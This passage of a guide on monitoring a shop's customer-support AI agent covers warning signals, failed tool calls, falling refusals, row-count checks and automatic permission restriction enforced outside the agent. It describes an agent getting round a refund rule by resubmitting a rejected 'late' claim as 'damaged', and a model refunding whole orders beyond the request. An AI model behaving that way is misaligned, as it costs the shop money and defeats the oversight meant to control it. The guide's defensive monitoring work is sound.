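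| Refunds for "damaged" soon after the tool rejected "late" | The agent is working around a rule | Review those refunds and block the second attempt |
| Many refunds of exactly $100 | The cap is too low for real cases, or someone is exploiting it | Compare the refunds with the customers' complaints |
| More requests for a broad tool | A typed tool is failing or missing | Repair or extend the typed tool |
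| More rows touched per call than expected | A missing condition or a faulty row policy | Stop the call and suspend the tool |

Failed tool calls are worth monitoring even though they do no damage themselves. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so detecting failed calls could reveal it early. A shop that discards errors because the agent eventually succeeded would lose that warning.

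Too few refusals can also be a bad sign. If refusals fall after a model change but the tools are the same, the new model may be using tools that don't fit the request, for instance by refunding a whole order when the customer wanted a replacement. Staff can detect this by reading a random sample of sessions that the agent marked as complete.

The number of rows touched per call is the easiest signal to automate, because the shop knows how many rows most of its tools should touch. `issue_refund` should never add more than one row. A customer's query should never return someone else's order, which software can check by comparing each order number in the result with the customer's own list. An alert to staff would come too late to stop a call that refunds every order, so the code should run these checks before it commits a change or releases a result.

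The joint guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when unexpected behaviour appears. The shop could, for example, switch the support agent to read-only tools after a failed row check and restore the refund tool only after an engineer has found the cause. The software that applies the rule must run outside the agent, and the agent must not be able to write to the log that software depends on.
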